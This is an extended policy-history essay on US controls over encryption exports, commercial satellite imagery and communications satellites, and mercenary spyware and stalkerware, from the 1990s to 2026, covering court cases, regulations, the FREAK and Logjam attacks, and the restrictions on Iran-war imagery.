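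In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The government answered that code can also operate a computer. Fletcher thought this argument went too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that should not let officials license speech. She then examined the licensing procedure, which let officials refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline once they referred an application to the president, and the applicant could not go to court.

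Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought source code could express ideas in some cases, but that most people who obtained encryption code wanted to run it rather than discuss it. He believed Bernstein could challenge the rules as applied to his own academic work, but should not have been able to overturn them for everyone.

The ruling has no force as precedent. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to have a larger panel rehear the case and withdrew the original panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Before the rehearing, Commerce relaxed its rules and the court sent the case back to Patel, whose own rulings bind no other court. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). A government lawyer had assured her that officials did not want researchers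 to email them each time they changed an algorithm, according to Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained the appellate ruling that survived. The Commerce Department had told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but might need a licence to post the same chapter online. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It did not strike down the licensing rules, but sent the case back for a lower court to consider the newly relaxed version. It added that national security can outweigh protected speech if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule reduces it. No appellate ruling still in force holds that requiring an export licence for source code is unconstitutional.

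### Relaxation, 1998 to 2000

In September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES, the administration said it would let companies export 56-bit products after a single review, without key recovery. In December it persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who agree on common export lists but issue their own licences, to accept limits of 64 bits on mass-market encryption and 56 bits on most other products. Until then the common list had exempted mass-market software. But the other members would not give special treatment to products with key recovery, and in 2000 they dropped the 64-bit limit.

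In January 2000, the Commerce Department issued rules that largely ended key-length limits on encryption exports. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after one technical review. They could also export "retail" products to foreign governments. Anyone could post publicly available encryption source code on the internet if they sent Commerce the address or a copy. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism remained banned.

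### Why the government retreated

Industry had long argued that foreign companies would sell the encryption that American companies could not export. A widely quoted survey by Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, including American ones. But the National Research Council committee studied brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found serious flaws, such as a British product that accepted a single character as a key. Commerce and the NSA had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. In 1996 the industry's argument was therefore more a prediction than a description of the market. It was stronger by 1999, when free software with strong encryption was easy to download.

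The industry's lobbying had a clearer effect. By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports, so the administration risked losing control of the policy to Congress. The courts probably influenced the exception for published source code, which gave academics most of what Bernstein wanted. The White House announced its new policy four months after the *Bernstein* ruling. But the government had won in *Karn* and at first instance in *Junger*, and the lawsuits do not explain why it also freed commercial products, which no court had ordered it to do.

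Opinion within the defence establishment had also changed. The Pentagon increasingly ran on commercial software and needed it to be secure. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre publicly backed the new policy. The FBI was more reluctant, and the administration proposed $80 million for a centre to help the bureau handle encrypted evidence. Outsiders have less evidence about opinion inside the NSA, but Michael Hayden, its director from 1999, later said that the agency had made up for the defeat in other ways, including bulk collection of data about communications. Pressure from Congress seems to best explain the timing, and the Pentagon's change of mind helps explain why nobody in the government blocked the move.

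The controls may still have done what the NSA wanted for a while. The National Research Council committee concluded that they had slowed the spread of encryption, since American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and foreign rivals had not replaced them. But it added that the controls could not affect the ciphers major powers designed for themselves. It also said that lack of interest was probably part of the reason few foreigners used encryption, since few Americans used it either. Officials had hoped only for delay, so the controls' end in 2000 does not show that they failed. Whether the delay justified the controls depends on what the NSA read in those years, which it has not disclosed.

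### What the limits cost

Most estimates of the economic cost came from opponents of the controls. In the mid-1990s the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobby group of computer company chief executives, warned that the industry could lose as much as $60 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs by 2000. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank with corporate backers that also joined a brief supporting Bernstein, put the loss to the economy at between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The National Research Council committee, which had no product to sell, suggested that lost sales were at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The larger figures depend heavily on how often customers who could not get strong encryption would have bought the whole computer system elsewhere.

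The export rules also left a security weakness that came to light in 2015. Web browsers and servers select a cipher when they start a secure connection, and many still supported the old export-grade options. In March, researchers at INRIA, a French institute, and Microsoft disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker on the network altered the browser's opening message to request a 512-bit export key from the server. Flawed browsers, including Apple's, accepted the weak key although they had requested a strong one. The attacker could factor it in about seven hours for roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers reused the same key until restarted, so a single calculation could expose many connections. More than a third of servers with trusted certificates were open to the attack, and the researchers demonstrated it on the NSA's public website.

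Logjam followed in May. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so browsers without the FREAK flaw were also at risk. The attacker forced both sides to use a 512-bit version of Diffie and Hellman's 1976 method for agreeing on a key. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. About 8% of the most popular secure websites were vulnerable. Software makers share the blame, since they could have removed the export options at any time after 2000. But they had added those options only because of the export limit, and the people at risk in 2015 included the Americans the policy was supposed to protect.

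### Controls still in force

Commerce's export bureau, renamed BIS in 2002, still controls encryption exports. Makers of ordinary consumer products can mostly classify them on their own and ship them without a licence. Makers of more sensitive items, such as high-capacity network equipment and code-breaking tools, must first submit technical details to BIS and the NSA, and need a licence to sell some of them to governments outside a list of favoured countries. Most products still cannot be exported to embargoed countries. Since 2021, people who publish encryption source code have had to notify BIS and the NSA by email only if the code uses an unpublished or home-made cipher.

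## Satellites, 1992 to 2026

Commercial communications satellites left the State Department's arms list in 1996, the same year as encryption. Congress put them back in 1998, and it took the industry until 2014 to get most of that decision reversed. The formal rules for companies that sell satellite images have been steadier. A civil agency has licensed these companies since 1992, with the Defense and State departments helping to set the terms. In practice, the government has influenced what they sell mostly through payments or requests, as it did during the Iran war of 2026.

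### Licences for pictures from space

Until the 1990s the most detailed pictures from orbit came from spy satellites. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 allowed American companies to enter the satellite imaging business if they obtained a licence from the Commerce Department, which gave the licensing work to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), best known for its weather forecasts. NOAA issues the licences, but the secretary of defence determines which conditions national security requires, and the secretary of state determines which ones foreign policy and treaty obligations require. NOAA then writes those conditions into the licence.

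Much of the argument has been about resolution, the width on the ground of one pixel in the image. An image with a resolution of 0.4 metres has 25 times as many pixels for the same piece of ground as one with a resolution of 2 metres, because each pixel covers 0.16 square metres instead of 4. A family car fills about two pixels in the coarser image and about 50 in the sharper one. An analyst could tell from the coarser image that something was parked there, and could probably tell a car from a van in the sharper one.

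In 1994 President Clinton issued a directive that let companies apply to sell satellite images with a resolution of 1 metre. Ikonos, the first satellite to deliver them, reached orbit in 1999. Officials later allowed sales at half a metre and, from 2014, at a quarter of a metre, partly because American companies warned that they would otherwise lose customers to foreign competitors.

### Shutter control and the Ikonos purchase

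The 1994 directive also set out what became known as shutter control. If the secretary of defence or the secretary of state finds that images of an area would endanger national security or foreign policy, the commerce secretary can order a company to stop photographing the area or stop selling the pictures. According to *Blind Spots*, a 2026 article in the Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally invoked this power.

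Officials may have avoided issuing an order partly because they might have to defend it in court. Press groups argued in the 1990s that such an order would be a prior restraint, the same objection Daniel Bernstein raised against licences for source code. CJR regards an order as largely safe from a First Amendment challenge because it would bind a satellite company rather than a news publisher, but no court has tested this view.

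The government could also restrict access to commercial images by buying exclusive rights to them, which was easier than issuing an order. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to its images of the area for about $1.9 million a month and kept them for two months. Critics suspected that the real aim was to keep evidence of bomb damage from the press, because the government's own satellites took sharper pictures. Officials replied that they needed the extra capacity and could share unclassified pictures with allies. Because this was a purchase, no cabinet secretary had to make a finding about national security, and newspapers had no order to challenge.

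### When foreign companies sell the same picture

A government can restrict access to satellite images by buying them all only while there is one seller. By the 2010s French and South Korean satellites were producing images with a resolution well under a metre, and American restrictions increasingly lost American companies business without keeping anything hidden. By then European governments had also begun building their own navigation system, Galileo, partly because the United States had deliberately degraded its civilian GPS signals.

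Images of Israel were the clearest case. A 1996 amendment sponsored by Senators Jon Kyl and Jeff Bingaman forbids US agencies to license satellite images of Israel more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. NOAA set the limit at 2 metres and applied it to the Palestinian territories too. American companies had to blur their images before selling them, which is why Gaza looked indistinct on popular online maps. From about 2012, customers could buy French images that were several times sharper.

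Two Oxford archaeologists, Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley, who used satellite pictures to monitor ancient sites, documented the imagery available from foreign suppliers and pressed NOAA to change the limit. NOAA kept the limit after a review in 2018 and changed it to 0.4 metres in 2020. The amendment had always tied the limit to what the market offered, but NOAA took about eight years to match it.

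In the same year, Commerce applied this reasoning to the whole industry. A 2019 draft rule would have kept heavy restrictions on many satellites, but companies objected so strongly that the department rewrote it. The final rule sorts satellites by who else sells comparable images.

| Tier | What the satellite produces | What the government can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images that foreign sellers already offer | Only the basic conditions in the statute, with no shutter-control orders |
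| 2 | Images that only US-licensed companies offer | Commerce can also order temporary limits on collection or sales |
| 3 | Images that nobody else offers | The same, plus extra conditions from Defense or State that normally expire within three years |

Commerce treats two products as comparable if a customer could use one in place of the other. It considers both image sharpness and how often each satellite returns to the same spot. Under the rule, any temporary limits the department can still order must apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". In 2023 NOAA removed 39 of the extra conditions from existing licences.

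In 1996 President Clinton suspended Commerce's duty to consider whether foreigners could buy similar encryption elsewhere. The 2020 rule on satellite images made the availability of similar images elsewhere decisive. It also left officials with much less formal power than they had in 2001, so a government that wanted to hide a whole region had more reason to use other means.

### Ukraine, 2025

Some of those means depend on contracts. The US government buys many satellite images from Vantor, called Maxar until 2025, and gives allied governments access to them through an online portal. In March 2025 President Trump paused intelligence support for Ukraine, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon body that runs the portal, suspended Ukrainian users' accounts. It restored access within days.

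NOAA had no part in Ukraine's loss of access. The US government had bought the images, and its contract let it choose whom to share them with. Ukraine could still try to buy images from other sellers, but it would have had to pay and wait. Other governments noticed how quickly an ally had lost access, and CJR reports that companies such as Vantor then saw more interest from states that wanted their own imaging systems.

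In May 2024, Ukraine itself had announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would use them.

### The Iran war, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. News organisations soon used commercial satellite images to check official accounts, and showed that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, where about 175 people died. President Trump denied this, although GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) notes that a US military investigation reportedly reached the same conclusion. Other images showed damage to American bases. Many came from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land once a day.

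On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby areas by four days. The delay did not cover Iran at first, and Al-Monitor (2026) noted that the company did not say whether the US authorities had asked for it. Within a week Planet extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran, saying that it had consulted experts inside and outside government. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March, and release them only case by case. This time it said that the US government had asked every provider to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold".

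Nobody has established which agency made the request. Planet referred only to the government, while the trade outlet SatNews (2026) attributed the request to the White House. The National Security Council, the White House science office and the Defense Intelligence Agency did not reply to CJR's questions. Commerce, NOAA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, declined to comment. In November the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in *The New York Times* that the Pentagon and the reconnaissance office would still not answer questions about the request, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

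The request appears to have had no legal authority behind it. The National (2026) pointed out that American companies hold licences under which Washington can limit the collection or distribution of images, but no official is known to have issued an order under them. Commentators often call the episode shutter control, which blurs the difference between an order and a request. A formal order would have had to come through Commerce and cover the smallest possible area for the shortest possible time. An indefinite halt across most of the Middle East, including Gaza and Lebanon, would have been hard to reconcile with those limits. A request did not have to meet them, and could come from an agency with no role in licensing.

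Planet also had commercial reasons to agree. Defence and intelligence work, the fastest-growing part of its business, grew by more than 50% in 2025. Bill Greer, a former Maxar employee who later co-founded a non-profit satellite service, told the BBC that when a company's largest customer is also its regulator, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin". He saw no legal mandate behind Planet's decision, Murphy reported in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*.

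Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, which is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that officials had asked all providers. Vantor said it had for years reserved the right to tighten access during conflicts, and was now limiting who could order new images or buy existing ones in parts of the Middle East (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). It already avoided releasing pictures of American and allied bases, so officials may have seen no need to ask. Satellogic, a smaller company, put Iran on a list of places where it checks buyers more closely and limits general sales, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. It did not answer CJR's questions, and BlackSky, another American provider, declined to comment.

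In early July, Planet reopened access to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March, according to an Israeli news site (Кенер, 2026, *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*). Access was still only partly restored in November, according to Ballinger and Toombs.

### Whether the withholding worked

The military case for some restriction was reasonable. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force captain now at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, told the BBC that Iran had few imaging satellites and that commercial pictures would help it choose targets and see whether its strikes had succeeded. In May, however, CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. Several news organisations had reported that Iran was getting images from China and targeting data from Russia. Also in May, the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for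 supplying Iran with satellite images.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for a delay but thought two weeks was enough to prevent targeting. He suspected that officials had wanted an indefinite halt because the pictures were embarrassing. His argument is strongest for ships, aircraft and troops, which will have moved after two weeks. It is weaker for fixed targets, because an old picture can still show an attacker that a radar survived the last strike and needs hitting again. That risk would justify withholding pictures of the bases, but it hardly explains why Planet's customers also lost access to pictures of Gaza.

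Journalists found other sources, with some loss of quality. *The Washington Post* took 128 satellite pictures published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against images from Copernicus, the European Union's free Earth-observation programme. The newspaper documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites (Kelevitch, 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). The restriction failed to conceal the damage and left reporters depending on pictures the enemy had selected. Christoph Koettl of *The New York Times* told the BBC that he could not tell cars from other vehicles in the blurrier European images. Charities lost information too. In Gaza, Oxfam had used satellite pictures to check whether water systems its staff could not reach were still working.

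Kevin O'Connell, who once ran the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other sellers soon offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped covering. The Commerce Department had expected this when it wrote the 2020 rule. The availability of these pictures suggests that the withholding restricted the public more than it restricted Iran. The effect on Iran is uncertain because nobody outside the two governments knows what Iran would have bought.

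On 26 May American diplomats also asked the EU to delay Copernicus images by 24 hours. The coordinates mark out a zone in the Gulf of Oman. News reports, including Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026), described a larger area, the Gulf. EU ministers agreed to the request on 13 July. The Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), the Spanish text of the decision, identifies the country that asked and gives the date of its request, the area, the length of the delay and the legal basis for it. The US government has not published any of these details about its request to Planet. On 29 July the Council declared the publication of the decision null and void in a one-sentence notice, *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026). The notice gave no reason and did not indicate whether the delay still applied.

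Gulf governments have responded by looking for suppliers that Washington cannot cut off. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites that can image the ground through cloud and darkness at a resolution of 25 centimetres. Kelevitch doubts that the satellites make the country independent, since it built them with a Finnish company and Finland applies EU export controls. He thinks the region has replaced one dependence with several others. Even so, having several suppliers makes it harder for any one government to impose a blackout.

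The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to write a new plan for regulating satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs warn that the plan could give officials more leverage over what the companies publish. The plan could also move part of the oversight from NOAA's licences, which rest on published rules, to intelligence contracts that outsiders seldom see.

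### Communications satellites go to Commerce and back to State

A communications satellite relays telephone calls, television and data. Security officials worried more about the rocket that launched it than about the satellite, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has much in common with a missile that carries a nuclear warhead. In the 1990s American companies increasingly launched satellites on Chinese rockets, which were cheap and available. This required American engineers to work closely with Chinese engineers, who might learn something useful for missiles.

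The State Department originally licensed commercial satellite exports under its arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). President George H. W. Bush's administration moved licensing of the less sensitive satellites to the Commerce Department in 1992. President Clinton moved the rest in 1996, although his secretary of state had opposed the change months earlier.

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral crashed seconds after take-off, killing at least six people on the ground. Insurers wanted an independent review before covering further launches. Loral led the review, which included engineers from Hughes, another American satellite maker. Loral sent the Chinese a report on the probable fault in the rocket's guidance system without first getting a licence from the State Department. Hughes had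 also discussed an earlier Long March failure with the Chinese in 1995. It had cleared that material with a Commerce Department official, who did not consult the Defense Department.

*The New York Times* reported on the affair in April 1998. Loral's chairman was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors, and Clinton had just approved another Chinese launch for Loral while prosecutors were investigating the company. Republicans accused the president of trading security for money. That October, Congress ordered all satellites and their parts back onto the munitions list, effective March 1999. Presidents had made the earlier moves by executive decision, but reversing this one would require a new act of Congress.

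A House select committee under Representative Christopher Cox was still investigating at the time. It finished its classified report in January 1999 and published a declassified version in May. The committee concluded that the companies' advice had helped make Chinese rockets more reliable, and that China could apply the lessons to missiles. In December, scholars at Stanford University published a critique that accused the committee of factual errors and unsupported conclusions. To settle the State Department's charges, Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, agreed to pay $32 million in 2003.

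The settlements support the view that the companies broke the rules, but they do not show how much China's missiles improved. They are also awkward evidence for the transfer. Loral's violation was failing to ask State for a licence it already needed, so State's authority had not prevented it. The Hughes case was better evidence that Commerce might approve something the Pentagon would have stopped. Congress could have met that concern by giving the Pentagon a veto over launches in China. Instead it moved licensing of all satellite exports to State, including sales to close allies.

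### "ITAR-free" satellites and the lost sales

Under the arms rules, a European company that put even one American component from the munitions list into a satellite needed the State Department's permission to export or launch the whole satellite. The department would not permit launches in China. Even for allied customers, the licensing rules could delay a project by months and restrict what engineers could say in a meeting.

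The French manufacturer Alcatel, whose space business later became part of Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing a satellite without controlled American parts. It advertised the model as "ITAR-free", and Chinese rockets launched several from 2005 to 2012. The State Department investigated and found that an American supplier, Aeroflex, had wrongly classified some electronic components and exported them without the proper licences, so the satellites did contain controlled American parts. Aeroflex settled for $8 million in 2013, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the model. The sales still show that foreign buyers would pay to avoid American rules, and American component makers lost orders as a result.

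Estimates of the total loss differ widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for American manufacturers, put it at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, space companies blamed the arms rules for $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about $590 million a year. In a later BIS survey, companies estimated their losses from 2009 to 2012 at between $988 million and $2 billion, or $250 million to $500 million a year. The trade association's total looks high because the surveyed companies also had an interest in a large figure, yet their estimates were much lower. Its total would be hard to reach without blaming the rules for most of the market share that American manufacturers lost.

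Figures for that share depend on the measure used. Campaigners for reform often said that the American share of the world market had fallen from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Industry figures for manufacturing revenue showed a smaller drop, from over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the following decade.

The controls were only one reason American manufacturers lost business. They took effect shortly before the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, when orders for large satellites collapsed worldwide. European manufacturers were merging into stronger companies with help from their governments, and would probably have won some of the American business anyway. Loral, the company at the centre of the scandal, recovered and was a leading builder of large commercial satellites by the end of the decade, while still under the State Department's rules. The "ITAR-free" satellites are the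 best direct evidence of harm, because their makers said they designed them to avoid the American rules, but only a handful were sold.

Pressure to return satellites to Commerce grew when Defense and State stopped defending the transfer. In a 2012 report to Congress, the two departments concluded that most communications satellites and some less capable imaging satellites could move to Commerce's list without harming national security. Congress repealed its 1998 requirement that State control satellite exports in a defence act that President Obama signed in January 2013. The new rules followed in May 2014 and took full effect that November. State kept control of satellites with particular military features. BIS took over most of the rest and allowed many exports to 36 friendly countries without an individual licence.

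Congress kept the restriction that had started the dispute. The 2013 act still bars satellite exports to China, and BIS's usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply to launches there. A European manufacturer can now buy American satellite parts much more easily, but it still cannot launch a satellite containing even one part from BIS's satellite list on a Chinese rocket.

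## Commercial spyware, 2008 to 2026

Critics of the spyware trade have mostly complained that controls were too weak, whereas American satellite makers spent 15 years complaining that export controls were too strict. Different agencies oversee the two main forms of spyware.

Stalkerware is sold to private buyers who want to watch a partner, a child or an employee. The buyer usually needs a few minutes alone with the unlocked phone to install an app, which then hides itself. The app copies messages, photos and locations to a website where the buyer can view them.

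Companies sell mercenary spyware to police forces and intelligence agencies, which use it to infect phones remotely. Some versions infect a phone when the target taps a link, and the most advanced exploit a flaw in the phone's software without any tap. The operator can then turn on the microphone and camera, and can read encrypted messages because the phone decrypts them for its owner. The best-known product is Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

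The FTC was well placed to act against stalkerware because its sellers advertise to the public and many of its victims are American phone owners. NSO sells to foreign governments, which the FTC cannot sue, and most of its known targets live abroad. Washington was also alarmed by the targeting of US government personnel rather than by harm to consumers. In late 2021 it emerged that Pegasus had been used against American embassy staff in Uganda. By 2023 the White House had counted at least 50 US personnel in ten countries as confirmed or suspected spyware targets.

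### The FTC's stalkerware cases

In 2008 the FTC sued CyberSpy, a Florida company that sold a program for secretly recording what people typed on their computers. CyberSpy showed customers how to disguise the program as a photo attached to an email. The 2010 settlement let the company stay in business but required it to stop helping customers disguise the program and to make sure that a computer's owner agreed to the installation.

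The FTC brought its first case over phone monitoring apps in 2019, against Retina-X. Hackers had twice broken into the company's data. The order allowed the company to sell monitoring apps only if buyers stated a legitimate purpose, such as watching their own young child. The apps also had to show an icon on the phone, except when a parent was monitoring a child.

A 2021 order banned SpyFone and Scott Zuckerman, who ran it, from the surveillance business entirely. SpyFone's apps appeared in a phone's settings as "System Service", and buyers had to disable some of the phone's security protections to install them. In 2018 an intruder took data on about 2,200 people from the company's server, and Zuckerman falsely told customers that he was working with security firms and law enforcement. Under the order, any other company he controls that collects personal information online must have a security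 programme and an outside assessment every two years.

In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new businesses. He argued that SpyFone had closed and that the new businesses had nothing to do with data collection. The FTC replied that outside assessments showed the businesses collected a good deal of personal information. It also said he had broken the order in its early years by submitting an assessment that relied on little more than his own assurances. About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed him. In December 2025 the commissioners voted 2-0 to deny his request, leaving the ban in place.

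### The intrusion-software dispute

In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, who decide by consensus, added items related to "intrusion software" to their common export list. The term covers software that evades a device's defences and then takes data or makes the device run an outsider's instructions. Members controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the software itself, because that could have made anyone who took an infected phone abroad an exporter.

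The control on knowledge caused the trouble. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code to exploit it, to prove to the program's maker that the flaw is real. An explanation of that code could count as knowledge for developing intrusion software, so a researcher might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its own product, or even to discuss the flaw with a foreign colleague in the same American office.

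BIS published a draft rule in May 2015 that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It planned to refuse most applications for products that could use flaws unknown to the software's maker. Most of the more than 260 comments on the draft were hostile. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Members of Congress from both parties also objected, and in 2016 the administration agreed to renegotiate the international text. In 2017 Wassenaar members exempted knowledge shared to report flaws or respond to cyber attacks.

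BIS adopted a rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. Companies can export most security products to most countries without a licence, but they need one for many sales to governments the US distrusts, and for any sale where they have reason to know that the buyer will break into other people's systems. The researchers' objections greatly improved the rule, but adopting it took eight years, and it had little effect on companies such as NSO, which exported from Israel.

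European governments applied the 2013 entry sooner, with mixed results. Italy required the Milan company Hacking Team to get licences to export its spyware, but then gave it a general licence covering many countries. In 2015 a hacker published the company's internal emails, which showed sales to Sudan and Ethiopia. They also showed that when officials briefly stopped its exports, the company had asked its customers in the Italian police and intelligence services for help. Italy withdrew the general licence in 2016.

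### Listings, purchasing rules and sanctions

In November 2021 BIS put the Israeli companies NSO and Candiru on the Entity List. According to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021), the listing carried a "presumption of denial", so officials would normally refuse licences to supply the companies with American goods. BIS said it listed them because foreign governments had used their tools against officials, journalists, activists and embassy workers. In 2023 it added Intellexa, the group behind the rival spyware Predator.

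President Biden limited the government's own purchases of commercial spyware in March 2023 with Executive Order 14093. The State Department announced visa restrictions in February 2024 and applied them to 13 people that April, without naming them. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, one of his associates and five companies. It added five more people and another company that September.

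| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion-software rule (2021) | Exporters of US technology | Certain sales of hacking systems without a licence |
| Entity List (from 2021) | Anyone supplying US goods or software | Supplying a listed company without a licence |
| Executive Order 14093 (2023) | Federal agencies | Operational use of spyware that poses a significant security risk to the government, or of foreign misuse |
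| Visa restrictions (2024) | People involved in spyware misuse, and their close relatives | Entry to the United States |
| Treasury sanctions (2024) | Americans, including banks | Almost all dealings with the listed people and companies, whose US assets are frozen |

None of these measures outlaws making spyware or selling it to foreign governments. The Entity List is narrower than sanctions, because it restricts what Americans supply to a company but does not stop them from investing in it or buying from it. The executive order allows an agency to use a spyware product that passes the order's tests, and it does not apply to state or local police.

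### What happened to the companies

NSO was soon in serious financial trouble. In the month of the listing, the credit-rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on roughly $500 million of debt. In 2022 NSO cut about 100 of its 700 jobs, and the American defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. However, the debt dated from a 2019 buyout, and journalists had exposed many of NSO's customers months before the listing.

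Israel also tightened its export controls. NSO needs a licence from the Israeli defence ministry for each foreign sale. In November 2021 the ministry reportedly cut the list of countries to which companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, dropping Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. NSO probably lost more customers because of this cut than because it lost access to American components. American pressure may have indirectly led to the cut.

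The wider market kept growing. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other participants in 42 countries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial spyware over the previous decade. In April 2026 it estimated that about 100 had access to it. Pegasus remained in use. In October 2026 researchers reported that it had been used against prominent Serbians, including a university rector who supported anti-government protests, weeks before parliamentary elections (Otto, 2026, *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom*).

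Paragon Solutions, founded in Israel in 2019, presented itself as the responsible alternative and said it sold only to democracies. An American private equity firm, AE Industrial Partners, bought it in 2024 and merged it with the US security contractor REDLattice. In January 2025 WhatsApp disclosed that about 90 of its users had been targeted with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. Independent researchers later confirmed infections among journalists and activists in Italy.

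Paragon cancelled its two contracts with Italian intelligence instead of investigating. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) relays an admission that the company has no technical way to know when a customer misuses the product. Paragon says its Graphite spyware stops working within about 12 hours without updates, so the company may be able to cut off a customer once someone else discovers the abuse.

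Despite the affair, Paragon and REDLattice took in $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29% more than the year before, and planned to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*. Listing would require them to disclose more about their business, which may help outsiders monitor it. The US government has thus punished particular companies while permitting others that are American-owned and that it may want as suppliers.

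### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over the use of Predator in Greece. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the removals shocked privacy advocates.

In September 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon without inviting other bids. The Biden administration suspended the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with Executive Order 14093. The order was still in force when the Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025, after Paragon had come under American ownership.

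In April 2026 ICE's acting director wrote to members of Congress that he had approved spyware for investigations of fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist groups, and that ICE complied with the order. He did not name the product. Michigan Public (2026) initially took the letter as the first sign that ICE was using Graphite. But procurement records showed that ICE had closed its Paragon contract in January, and by May reporters considered it unclear whether the agency had access to Graphite. ICE may have obtained Graphite through another contractor or chosen a different tool.

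Congress has learned little more. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026), wrote to ICE in July that his staff had been asking for a briefing since December and had received no substantive answer. He asked how often ICE had used Graphite against people in the United States and requested the compliance reports that the executive order requires agencies to send to the White House. Those reports are not public, which makes it hard to check an agency's assurance that it obeys the order.

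NSO is seeking the same kind of rehabilitation. In October 2025 it confirmed that American investors, reportedly led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds, had taken control. It then appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as chairman. NSO has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020 and is thought to be mainly seeking removal from the Entity List. It told a court that future use of Pegasus by American agencies was "reasonably foreseeable". In June 2026, under its new owners, the company was still subject to Israeli oversight and export rules.

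### WhatsApp's lawsuit

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued NSO in 2019, two years before BIS acted, for exploiting a flaw in the service to deliver Pegasus to about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it worked for. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because the immunity statute protects foreign states, not private contractors.

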